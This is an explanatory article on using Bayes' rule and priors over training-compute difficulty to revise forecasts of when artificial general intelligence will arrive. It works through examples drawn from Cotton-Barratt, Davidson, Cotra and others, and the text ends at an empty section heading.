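# Revising AI forecasts when key parameters, such as how hard AI is to build, are uncertain

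## Uncertain parameters, scenarios and Bayes' rule

AI forecasting assigns probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a certain year. AGI here means AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. Much of the uncertainty comes from quantities that nobody can yet measure, especially how hard AGI is to build. A forecaster can treat such a quantity as an unknown parameter by listing its possible values, giving each a probability, working out what to expect if each were true, and updating the probabilities as results come in. The updates follow Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the British cleric Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject was published posthumously in 1764.

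### Difficulty instead of a date

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive usually give a year, which combines several unknowns: what counts as AGI, how much work it takes, how fast the resources for that work grow, and luck. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of AGI by a given year or the year corresponding to a given probability. A date alone is also hard to revise, because it doesn't show how far the forecast should move when a new system passes a demanding test.

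*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a 2014 essay from the Global Priorities Project, defines a problem's difficulty as the amount of resources, D, needed to solve it, with no partial solution before that threshold. Giving every child a laptop is a large task, but its cost is fairly predictable. The essay argues that people do not know D even to within a factor of ten for building a working fusion reactor, proving the Goldbach conjecture or creating a machine superintelligence. If D were known, the chance of success would jump from zero to one at the threshold. When D is uncertain, the chance rises gradually as more resources are invested.

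For AI, the usual measure is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the largest training runs have likely passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the compute behind the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is three orders of magnitude above 10<sup>26</sup>.

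A target in raw FLOP becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Effective compute corrects for this. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a baseline. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as the baseline counts as 10<sup>27</sup>. The correction is rough because the rate of improvement is uncertain. The post's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The gain can also depend on the size of the run. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind most current models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

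In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, its author gave an example of a belief about difficulty on this scale. The estimate for "transformative" AI, which people usually define by its effects on the world, centred on about 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If the distribution is bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, roughly two thirds of the probability lies between 10<sup>29</sup> and 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, and no single order of magnitude holds more than about 13%. That easily meets the Global Priorities Project's rough test for not knowing how hard a problem is, which is that no range from X to 10X holds more than 30%.

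Converting an estimate of how hard AI is to build into a date requires an assumption about the pace of progress. A gap of six orders of magnitude closes in about 8.6 years if effective compute grows fivefold a year, but the same gap closes in about 3.5 years if there are also tenfold annual efficiency gains. Estimating difficulty and pace separately lets forecasters correct one without changing the other. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which estimates both the compute that AGI needs and the speed at which the field approaches it, originally predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then advanced faster than expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s once it includes the newer data.

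### Parameters, observations, scenarios and forecasts

A parameter is an unknown quantity in the forecaster's model of the world, such as the compute needed for AGI. An observation is an event that people can check, including the failure of something to happen by a deadline. Many of the observations that matter in 2026 concern AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies the ability to act and directly affect their surroundings as the main difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

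A scenario is a described course of future events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The report lists several possible causes of a stall, including diminishing returns from larger training runs, limited access to computing resources and a sharp drop in investment. Of these, only the first would be much evidence of how hard AGI is to build. A drop in investment could halt progress even if AGI were within reach. The difficulty of building AGI therefore makes some scenarios more likely and others less likely, but doesn't determine which one occurs.

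The same report calls all four scenarios plausible and finds little expert consensus on which is most likely. The scenarios are useful for planning, but they become a forecast only when someone assigns them probabilities.

### The rule

Write θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub> and so on for the possible values of the parameter, and E for an observation. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of each value:

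$$P(\theta_i \mid E) = \frac{P(\theta_i)\,P(E \mid \theta_i)}{\sum_j P(\theta_j)\,P(E \mid \theta_j)}$$

The vertical bar means "given that". P(θ<sub>i</sub>) is the prior, the probability of the value before the observation, and P(θ<sub>i</sub> | E) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. P(E | θ<sub>i</sub>) is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if that value is true. Each posterior is the prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all the values so that the posteriors add up to one.

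The likelihood is easy to confuse with the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with American deaths in the year 2000. Of the people who died, 57% were 75 or older, but only 8.2% of people 75 or older died. Similarly, a result can be very likely if AGI is easy to build without making it very likely that AGI is easy to build.

To compare two values directly, divide one posterior by the other. The total cancels, which leaves

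$$\frac{P(\theta_i \mid E)}{P(\theta_j \mid E)} = \frac{P(\theta_i)}{P(\theta_j)} \times \frac{P(E \mid \theta_i)}{P(E \mid \theta_j)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the observation multiplies the odds. Two forecasters with very different priors can still agree on this ratio, and then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any remaining dispute comes from their priors. This works best where the likelihoods are objective, as with a medical test of known accuracy. There is no record of many worlds in which AGI was hard to build, so AI forecasters have to judge the likelihoods as well as the priors. To judge a likelihood, a forecaster has to suppose that a hypothesis is true and work out what should follow, even if they think the hypothesis is unlikely. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that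 this is the hard part, and that even the people who proposed the main competing views of AI development often cannot do it for each other's views.

The forecast itself is an average. If A is the event of interest, say AGI by a set date, its predictive probability is

$$P(A) = \sum_i P(\theta_i)\,P(A \mid \theta_i)$$

that is, the chance of A under each value of the parameter, weighted by the probability of that value. Models with many parameters get the same average by simulation. The AI Futures Project runs its model many times with different parameter settings, some of which rest on data and the rest, by its own account, on intuitive guesses.

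### A worked example

Suppose that AGI is either easy, medium or hard to build, and that a forecaster gives these the probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. "Hard" includes the possibility that current methods never get there. The chance of AGI by the set date is 0.8 if it is easy, 0.3 if medium and 0.05 if hard. The forecast is then

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.015 = 0.375,

or 37.5%. None of the three difficulties, taken alone, predicts 37.5%. The figure describes the forecaster's mixture of beliefs.

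Suppose the next milestone is an agent that completes month-long software projects by itself before some nearer deadline. The forecaster gives this a probability of 0.8 if AGI is easy to build, 0.4 if it is medium and 0.1 if it is hard, and an agent then reaches the milestone in time.

| Difficulty | Prior | Likelihood of the milestone | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Chance of AGI by the date |
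|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.43 | 1.00 | |

The products add up to 0.43, which is the probability the forecaster gave the milestone beforehand. Dividing each product by 0.43 gives the posteriors. To get the new forecast, the forecaster weights the same three chances of AGI by these posteriors: 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.3 + 0.07 × 0.05, or about 56%.

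The forecast rises mainly because "hard" becomes much less probable. Easy and hard started out equally probable, but the milestone was eight times as likely under easy (0.8) as under hard (0.1), so easy ends up eight times as probable. Medium falls only from 0.40 to 0.37, because its likelihood of 0.4 was close to the average of 0.43. If the deadline had passed without the milestone, the likelihoods would have been 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the forecast would have dropped to about 23%. Weighted by their chances of 43% and 57%, the forecasts for the two possible outcomes average to the original 37.5%, as Bayes' rule requires.

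The calculation rests on an assumption that is easy to miss. The chances of AGI in the last column stayed at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05 after the milestone. In other words, given the difficulty, the milestone has no further bearing on the date:

$$P(A \mid \theta_i, E) = P(A \mid \theta_i)$$

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) includes the same condition in its general definition of a prediction problem, where the target is independent of the data once the hidden quantity is known. This condition is doubtful for AI agents. An agent that completes month-long projects could itself speed up AI research, which would bring AGI closer at any given difficulty. If that raised the chance of AGI under "medium" difficulty from 0.3 to 0.4, the forecast would be 60% instead of 56%. Coarse categories are a second problem. "Medium" covers a range of difficulties, and reaching the milestone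 makes the easier end of that range more likely, so the chance of AGI within the category should also rise a little. Finer categories reduce this second problem but not the first, which requires a separate estimate of how the milestone changes the pace of research.

### Impressive results that change nothing

Suppose that instead of the milestone, the forecaster sees a result they had thought only 2% likely, whatever the difficulty of AGI. Multiplying each prior by 0.02 gives 0.006, 0.008 and 0.006, and dividing these by their sum, 0.02, returns the priors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The forecast therefore stays at 37.5%, as it would after a result that was 90% likely under every difficulty. For given priors, the posterior depends only on how the likelihoods compare with one another, however surprising the observation is overall.

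The same reasoning applies to a series of results, where the likelihood of each later one has to take the earlier ones as given. Suppose a second milestone follows the first, and that it looked just as hard beforehand, with the same likelihoods of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. Multiplying these in again would raise the forecast to 67%. But if any agent that reaches the first milestone has a 95% chance of reaching the second, however hard AI is to build, the second result adds nothing and the forecast should stay at 56%. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* makes this point with the language model GPT-4. A theory of AI that did not predict GPT-4, or how well human feedback would work for controlling it, should lose some credibility. It should not lose more each time a paper shows another way to steer the same kind of model, since hardly anyone who had accepted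 the first results would have expected the later ones to fail.

### Ignorance and chance

Even if the forecaster learned for certain that AGI is easy to build, the forecast would be 80%, leaving a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive by the date. Statisticians call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric. Uncertainty about how hard AGI is to build is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns against the common mistake of confusing the two. When physicists count random events and the error bar on the estimated rate shrinks, they are learning a parameter, but each event remains as random as before.

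Young splits the total into these two parts with a standard measure, which also applies to the example. Measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, the original 37.5% forecast has an uncertainty of about 0.95. About 0.66 bits would remain on average if the difficulty were known, and about 0.30 come from not knowing it. After the milestone, the part that comes from not knowing the difficulty falls to 0.24 bits. But the total rises to 0.99 because 56% is closer to a coin toss than 37.5% is, so the forecaster knows more about the difficulty but is slightly less sure about the date.

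More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks often describe it as the kind that more data removes. Young proves this with a simple construction in which a hidden bit is either 0 or 1 and data can come from two sources. Observations from the first source are fair coin flips whatever the bit is, while a single observation from the second reveals it. Someone who collects data only from the first source will never learn anything about the bit. If a small share of the data comes from the second source, they can learn it, but the number of observations needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. A forecaster who follows a hundred benchmarks that every view of AI's difficulty predicts equally well is in much the same position as someone using only the first source, and would do better to look for one test on which those views make different predictions.

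*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) describes the distinction between aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) as clear only within a given model, since uncertainty that is aleatoric in one model can be epistemic in another. In the three-difficulty example, there is still a 20% chance that AGI misses the date if it is easy to build, and a collapse in AI investment is one way that could happen. A forecaster who thinks investors' behaviour is partly predictable can make it a second parameter, with its own prior and likelihoods. Evidence can then reduce some of the uncertainty behind that 20%.

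## Starting beliefs about how hard AI is to build

The worked example assigned probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to easy, medium and hard without justification. A real forecast needs a prior over a continuous range of difficulties, measured in years, research effort or training compute. AGI has no close precedents, so forecasters can't take its difficulty directly from past cases. Some start from almost complete ignorance, and some set a lowest and a highest plausible difficulty. Others draw on the record of other research fields or the biology of the brain. These approaches produce quite different forecasts even before any findings from AI research are considered.

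### Not knowing the scale

Suppose someone has no idea whether a problem will take days or centuries. Changing the unit of measurement should then make no difference to the shape of their beliefs, and only a power law meets that condition. In a power law, the probability density at difficulty D is proportional to 1/D<sup>1+α</sup>, where α is a fixed number. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the Global Priorities Project's essay on problems of unknown difficulty, uses this scale-free prior as his model of extreme ignorance. Failed effort then removes the low end. If people have spent z resources without success, D must be greater than z, and the remaining probabilities form a Pareto distribution:

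$$P(D > d \mid D > z) = \left(\frac{z}{d}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad d \ge z$$

The smaller α is, the more probability goes to very high difficulties. With α = 1, a problem that is still unsolved after 70 years of work has a 50% chance of being solved in the next 70. With α = 0.5, the chance is 29%. The hazard, meaning the chance of success from the next unit of resources given no success so far, is α/z, so it falls as more resources are spent without success.

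Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) applied the Pareto distribution to AI in *Predicting AGI*. According to *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of the work, they predict when people will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI will arrive. They compare this to a plane starting to taxi to the runway, some time before it takes off. Cotton-Barratt points out that a Pareto distribution always leaves a real chance of success in the very near future, even when everyone can see that the solution is not close. Predicting the earlier event avoids this problem.

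Why should difficulty follow a power law at all? A reader of the Global Priorities Project essay asked this, and also asked whether any set of solved problems fits one. Cotton-Barratt answered that he wasn't really defending the Pareto distribution, and pointed to the fuller case that Fallenstein and Mennen make. They argue from dimensional analysis, which is the point about units, and from stable distributions, a family that keeps its form when independent quantities are added together. They also argue from an unknown hazard, and that argument is short enough to reconstruct. If the hazard is a constant λ, the chance of no success by time t is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Giving every positive λ equal weight and adding up yields

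$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{t}$$

so a problem still unsolved at time z remains unsolved at a later time t with probability z/t. That is the Pareto distribution with α = 1, and weighting the values of λ differently gives other values of α.

These arguments derive the power law from the forecaster's ignorance. They give no evidence that the difficulties of real research problems follow one. The hazard argument also assumes a constant hazard, which is doubtful for a growing field. Cotton-Barratt sees no way to find α by pure reasoning and suggests estimating it from a very broad class of solved problems.

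The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of resource. With α = 1, a tenfold increase in resources has a 90% chance of bringing success. If the resource is calendar time, that increase would take AI research more than 600 years. If it is training compute growing fivefold a year, the increase would take about 17 months, and AGI would be nearly certain within two years. For the next tenfold increase in compute to have at most a 30% chance of bringing success, α has to be below about 0.15.

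### Setting a floor and a ceiling

At α = 0 the power law gives every order of magnitude the same probability, but the total is then infinite unless the range has ends. Cotton-Barratt's own proposal is to supply them. He argues that people who don't know a problem's difficulty to within a factor of ten should hold beliefs that look like a wide, smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. Drawing the exact hump is laborious, so he replaces it with a flat box running from x, the lowest plausible difficulty, to y, the highest. This is a log-uniform prior, and the chance of success before spending z resources is the share of the box that lies below z:

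$$P(D \le z) = \frac{\log(z/x)}{\log(y/x)}$$

Every doubling of resources inside the box therefore adds the same chance of success. The box also makes it easy to check Cotton-Barratt's 30% limit on any tenfold range. A box covering w orders of magnitude puts a probability of 1/w on each, so it meets the limit only if it spans at least 3.3 of them. He thinks the box is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the middle of the range.

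If z resources have failed, the forecaster cuts off the part of the box below z and rescales the rest. The hazard becomes

$$\frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/z)}$$

which has the same 1/z as the Pareto hazard, with 1/ln(y/z) in place of α. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people can judge the ends of a box more easily than the shape of a tail.

The forecast still depends heavily on the box's endpoints. Take a box that starts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If it stops at 10<sup>32</sup>, the next order of magnitude has a 17% chance of producing AGI. If it stops at 10<sup>41</sup>, the chance is 7%. Someone who can't say why the ceiling belongs at one of these points rather than the other has no good reason for either forecast. A hard ceiling also makes the hazard climb without limit as resources approach it. If AGI still hasn't arrived when resources reach the ceiling, the forecaster has given a probability of zero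 to what happened, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. The simplest protection is to assign some probability to difficulties above the ceiling.

### Borrowing from other research fields

An older approach treats each year of research as a trial that might succeed. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the same reasoning to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. His rule of succession assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. After n straight failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so there had been 64 failed years by 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance within the next 16 years.

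Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), argues that this estimate is too high because the rule starts too high. Before any research has been done, it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed. Sixty-four years of failure lower the estimate considerably, but nothing else in the rule does. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects seldom succeed in their first year, and a forecaster who takes this into account also gets a lower estimate in 2020.

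Davidson's AGI is one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He keeps Laplace's trials but replaces the flat prior over p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers fix the curve. The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that opinion, as if they had already seen v successes before the work began. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

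$$E(p) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. For an example of v's effect, suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and the first 100 years pass without success. The chance for the following year falls to 1/1100 if v is 0.1, to 1/200 if v is 1, and only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson finds the drop to 1/1100 much too large and the drop to 1/110 too small, and prefers v between 0.5 and 1.

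The first-trial probability matters most. He estimates it from four groups of comparable cases.

| Comparison | First-trial probability per year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious view, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
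| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers the ambitious technologies the most relevant group. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so he has to adjust for the projects that failed. The conjectures have the best data but are the least connected to AGI. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak, favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and picks about 1/300 if he has to name one number. With one virtual success, this means a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years of research and a 50% chance in the first 299.

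With N = 300, v = 1 and 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of failure is 363/364 in that year, 364/365 in the year after, and so on. Over 16 years almost everything cancels:

$$1 - \frac{363}{364} \times \frac{364}{365} \times \cdots \times \frac{378}{379} = 1 - \frac{363}{379} = \frac{16}{379} \approx 4.2\%$$

The ends of his preferred range, 1/1000 and 1/100, give 1.5% and 8.9%.

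Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 is about 8%, roughly twice the result of this calculation. Most of the difference comes from what he counts as a trial. He considers a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. He uses percentages because he is unsure of the required effort to within several orders of magnitude. A field that grows faster completes more of these percentage-based trials each year. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, so counting researcher-years raises the forecast from 4% to 8%. Counting compute raises it to 15%. His central estimate starts with 30% of the weight on each of the three definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible. His low and high estimates are 1% and 18%.

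The starting date makes less difference unless the forecaster started out optimistic. Davidson also tries 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Starting later means counting fewer years of failure, which raises the forecast from 8.9% to 12% when the first-trial probability is 1/100 but leaves it at 1.5% when that probability is 1/1000.

Treating research as a string of identical trials is unrealistic and gives AGI too high a chance of arriving in early years such as 1957. Davidson checks how much this matters with a model in which AGI needs several independent achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. If the chance of AGI in the first century stays fixed at about 25%, the 4.2% forecast becomes 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The starting belief about difficulty matters much more, since changing the first-trial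 probability from 1/3000 to 1/50 moves the forecast from 0.5% to 12%.

The framework deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. Its forecasts suit someone who knows only three things about AI since 1956: how many researchers the field uses, how much compute it uses, and that AGI has not arrived. Someone who has followed AI up to 2026 has a great deal of evidence to add to this starting point.

### Estimating computation from biology

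Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) contrasts this approach with that of Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy considers how AI might work. Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, then projected when developers could afford it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, calls this the most influential framework of its type.

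The biological quantities, or anchors, come from simple multiplication. Davidson uses one estimate that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a person uses roughly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to grow up and learn. Cotra estimates that all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history performed 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. These two anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the forecast depends almost entirely on how the forecaster weights them. Cotra's mixture gave a median of around 2050, with substantial probability in the 2030s and 2040s. Sarma and colleagues report that newer data on compute and algorithms bring the central estimate to around 2030.

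To turn an anchor into a prior, someone must decide how likely AGI is by the time compute reaches that anchor. Davidson tries several ways of doing this, and his results depend heavily on the choice. In the table, "start" is the level of compute at which he begins to count failures. The percentages are chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, under two assumptions about the cost of the largest training run by then.

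| Prior over the compute that AGI needs | 100 million dollars | 100 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance by 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (human lifetime), start in 1956 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Even chance by 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP (evolution), start at 10<sup>21</sup> | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, with 20% kept back for more | 15% | 29% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 a year, converted to compute | 7% | 13% |

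Running a brain-sized system for two weeks while its developers look for faults would take 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The log-uniform row spreads 80% of the probability over 20 orders of magnitude, which puts 4% in each. In the cheaper case, compute grows by about 3.3 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2036, two of them from falling prices and the rest from higher spending. That gives a probability of 13%, which rises to 15% after removing the levels that training runs had already passed. These columns are useful for comparing priors, but they no longer describe the likely pace of compute growth. The cheaper case implies that the largest training run in 2036 will use roughly 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and developers had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> by early 2026.

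One result in the table looks backwards. The evolution anchor makes AGI seem vastly harder than the lifetime anchor does, yet it gives the higher forecast. The lifetime version starts counting in 1956 and expected AGI with a probability of about one half by 2020, so its failure to appear counts heavily against success soon. The evolution version starts at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which the largest runs had only recently passed, and so has few failures to count. With one virtual success, the chance over the next m orders of magnitude is approximately

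$$\frac{m}{B + n + m}$$

where B is the distance in orders of magnitude from the start to the anchor and n is how many of them have already gone by. For evolution in the cheaper case, this is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. Starting the lifetime anchor at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP as well would give 3.3/(3 + 2.5 + 3.3), or about 38% instead of 8.9%. Two forecasters could accept the same biology and the same history of AI, and still differ by a factor of four because of where they start counting.

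Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has a more basic objection, recounted on the wiki page *Moore's Law*. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that AGI would need a computer with the brain's processing power. Yudkowsky points out that the brain also uses about 20 watts of electricity, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy very differently from brains, and he argues that they will use computation very differently too. If he is right, the size of an anchor carries little information about how hard AGI is, and a forecaster who centres a prior on it has largely decided the answer before looking at any evidence.

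Davidson uses the biological hypotheses as rough guides, without claiming that any of them is literally true. He is somewhat reassured that they lead to forecasts broadly similar to those from his other methods. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, since every row of the table uses the same projections of price and spending. Sarma and colleagues defend compute-based models because using them requires people to state assumptions that others can examine and dispute. This is a good reason to write the anchors down, though it does not make them accurate.

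Yudkowsky's argument is weaker when biological estimates set only the limits of the prior. A log-uniform prior from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP assumes only that AGI probably takes more computation than running a brain-sized system for two weeks and less than repeating evolution. It doesn't assume that machines compute as brains do. Even the upper limit is uncertain, because it counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment.

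Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that people could certainly solve by a tedious method that takes 100,000 units of effort, while they hope for a shortcut. A sensible prior doesn't extend far beyond 100,000. It has a spike there, for the chance of finding no shortcut, and spreads the rest of the probability over lower difficulties. Evolution is the closest thing in AI to a known slow method. A Pareto distribution has no upper limit, and Davidson shows that his own framework also handles such limits badly. Suppose AGI cannot take less than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and has a 90% chance of taking less than 10<sup>40</sup>. His long-tailed distributions can meet both conditions only by putting more than half the probability below 10<sup>23</sup>. A log-uniform prior with the same limits puts about 14% there. Davidson therefore recommends the log-uniform prior to anyone who has good grounds for an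 upper limit, and his own framework otherwise.

### Tasks that may be impossible

All of these distributions assume that enough effort will eventually succeed, unless the forecaster reserves some probability for the task being impossible. A reader of the Global Priorities Project essay tested this assumption by asking how long one should expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it works. Cotton-Barratt replied that his model gives the chance of success assuming the task is possible. For a decision made today, he would multiply the value of the work by the current best estimate of the probability that the task is possible. The reader then described an engineer who gives a bridge design a 25% chance of being possible and expects to lower that estimate below 10% after a certain amount of fruitless work. The engineer's decision about when to stop depends on how this estimate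 changes.

Bayes' rule gives the change directly. Let u be the initial probability that the task is impossible, and F the chance that people would have succeeded by now if it were possible. After failure so far, the probability of impossibility is

$$\frac{u}{u + (1-u)(1-F)}$$

Davidson works this out for AGI with u = 20%, calendar-year trials from 1956 and one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Probability of impossible by 2020 | AGI by 2036 with 20% on impossible | AGI by 2036 if certainly possible |
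|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

For someone who always thought AGI would take centuries, 64 years without it are almost no evidence that it is impossible. They are much stronger evidence for someone who gave it a 10% chance in the first year, and the formula moves most of that person's belief to "impossible". Their forecast ends up lower than that of the person who started at 1/50. Davidson finds such a large shift implausible and treats it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

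The initial probability to assign to a task being impossible depends on the task. Humans are an existing example of general intelligence, and most experts think AGI is feasible in principle, so Davidson puts only 10% on AGI being impossible in his central estimate. He would put much more on the impossibility of turning lead into gold by alchemy. He also raises the AGI figure slightly to cover the case where AGI is possible but needs so many independent breakthroughs that a century of work would have almost no chance of producing it.

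## What the failure to reach AGI so far tells a forecaster

By late 2026, developers were training AI systems with more compute than ever and still had not built AGI. A forecaster can use this fact without judging how impressive any system is. It rules out the lower estimates of how hard AGI is to build, which raises the median. It can also raise the chance that the next increase in compute will produce AGI. When compute grows quickly, even a modest chance per order of magnitude of compute becomes a high chance per year.

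### Removing the difficulties already passed

Let z be the compute of the largest training run so far, and assume for now that AGI would already exist if its difficulty D were below z. The forecaster then rules out difficulties below z and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same. Someone who thought 10<sup>28</sup> and 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP equally likely before a failure at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP still thinks so afterward.

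According to the Global Priorities Project essay, this update holds only if people would have recognised success had they achieved it. That is less obvious for AGI than for a mathematical proof, so the forecaster needs to define AGI first.

The hazard at z is the probability density there divided by the probability of getting that far without success. For a log-uniform prior from x to y, this is

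$$\frac{1/\left(z\ln(y/x)\right)}{\ln(y/z)/\ln(y/x)} = \frac{1}{z(\ln y - \ln z)}$$

The floor x cancels out of the hazard, so two forecasters with log-uniform priors can disagree about the lowest plausible difficulty and still have the same hazard, as long as they share a ceiling and research has passed both their floors. A Pareto distribution's starting point cancels in the same way, leaving a hazard of α/z.

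A hazard per operation is far too small to be useful, but multiplying it by z ln 10 gives a rate per order of magnitude. For the log-uniform prior, this rate is 1/R, where R is the number of orders of magnitude left below the ceiling. For the Pareto distribution, it is about 2.3α, however much compute people have already used.

For example, a log-uniform prior from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> operations puts 10% of its probability on each order of magnitude and has a median of 10<sup>30</sup>. A Pareto distribution that starts at 10<sup>25</sup> has the same median if α is about 0.06.

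| Compute reached without AGI | Log-uniform: chance in the next order | Log-uniform: median | Pareto: chance in the next order | Pareto: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 10% | 10<sup>30</sup> | 13% | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 12.5% | 10<sup>31</sup> | 13% | 10<sup>32</sup> |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 20% | 10<sup>32.5</sup> | 13% | 10<sup>35</sup> |
| 10<sup>33</sup> | 50% | 10<sup>34</sup> | 13% | 10<sup>38</sup> |

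Each order of magnitude of research that fails to produce AGI removes one order from the bottom of the log-uniform distribution, so its median rises by half an order. Research has meanwhile risen by a full order, so it is half an order closer to the median. The Pareto median rises by a full order each time and stays five orders ahead. Even so, the Pareto distribution initially gives the higher chance of success in the next order. According to MIRI's announcement of Fallenstein and Mennen's work, this is why a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed distribution with the same median does.

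Failure can make the next attempt more promising, but it lowers the chance of reaching AGI by any fixed level of compute. Under the log-uniform prior, the chance of AGI by 10<sup>30</sup> drops from 50% to 37.5% once runs of 10<sup>27</sup> have failed. The chance for the next order of magnitude rises only because the probability is spread over fewer remaining orders.

The failure to reach AGI so far also does little to show which of the two priors is better. The log-uniform prior gave an 80% chance of getting from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> without AGI, and the Pareto prior gave 76%. Failure up to 10<sup>33</sup> would be better evidence, since the chances of that are 20% under the log-uniform prior and 33% under the Pareto.

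### From orders of magnitude to years

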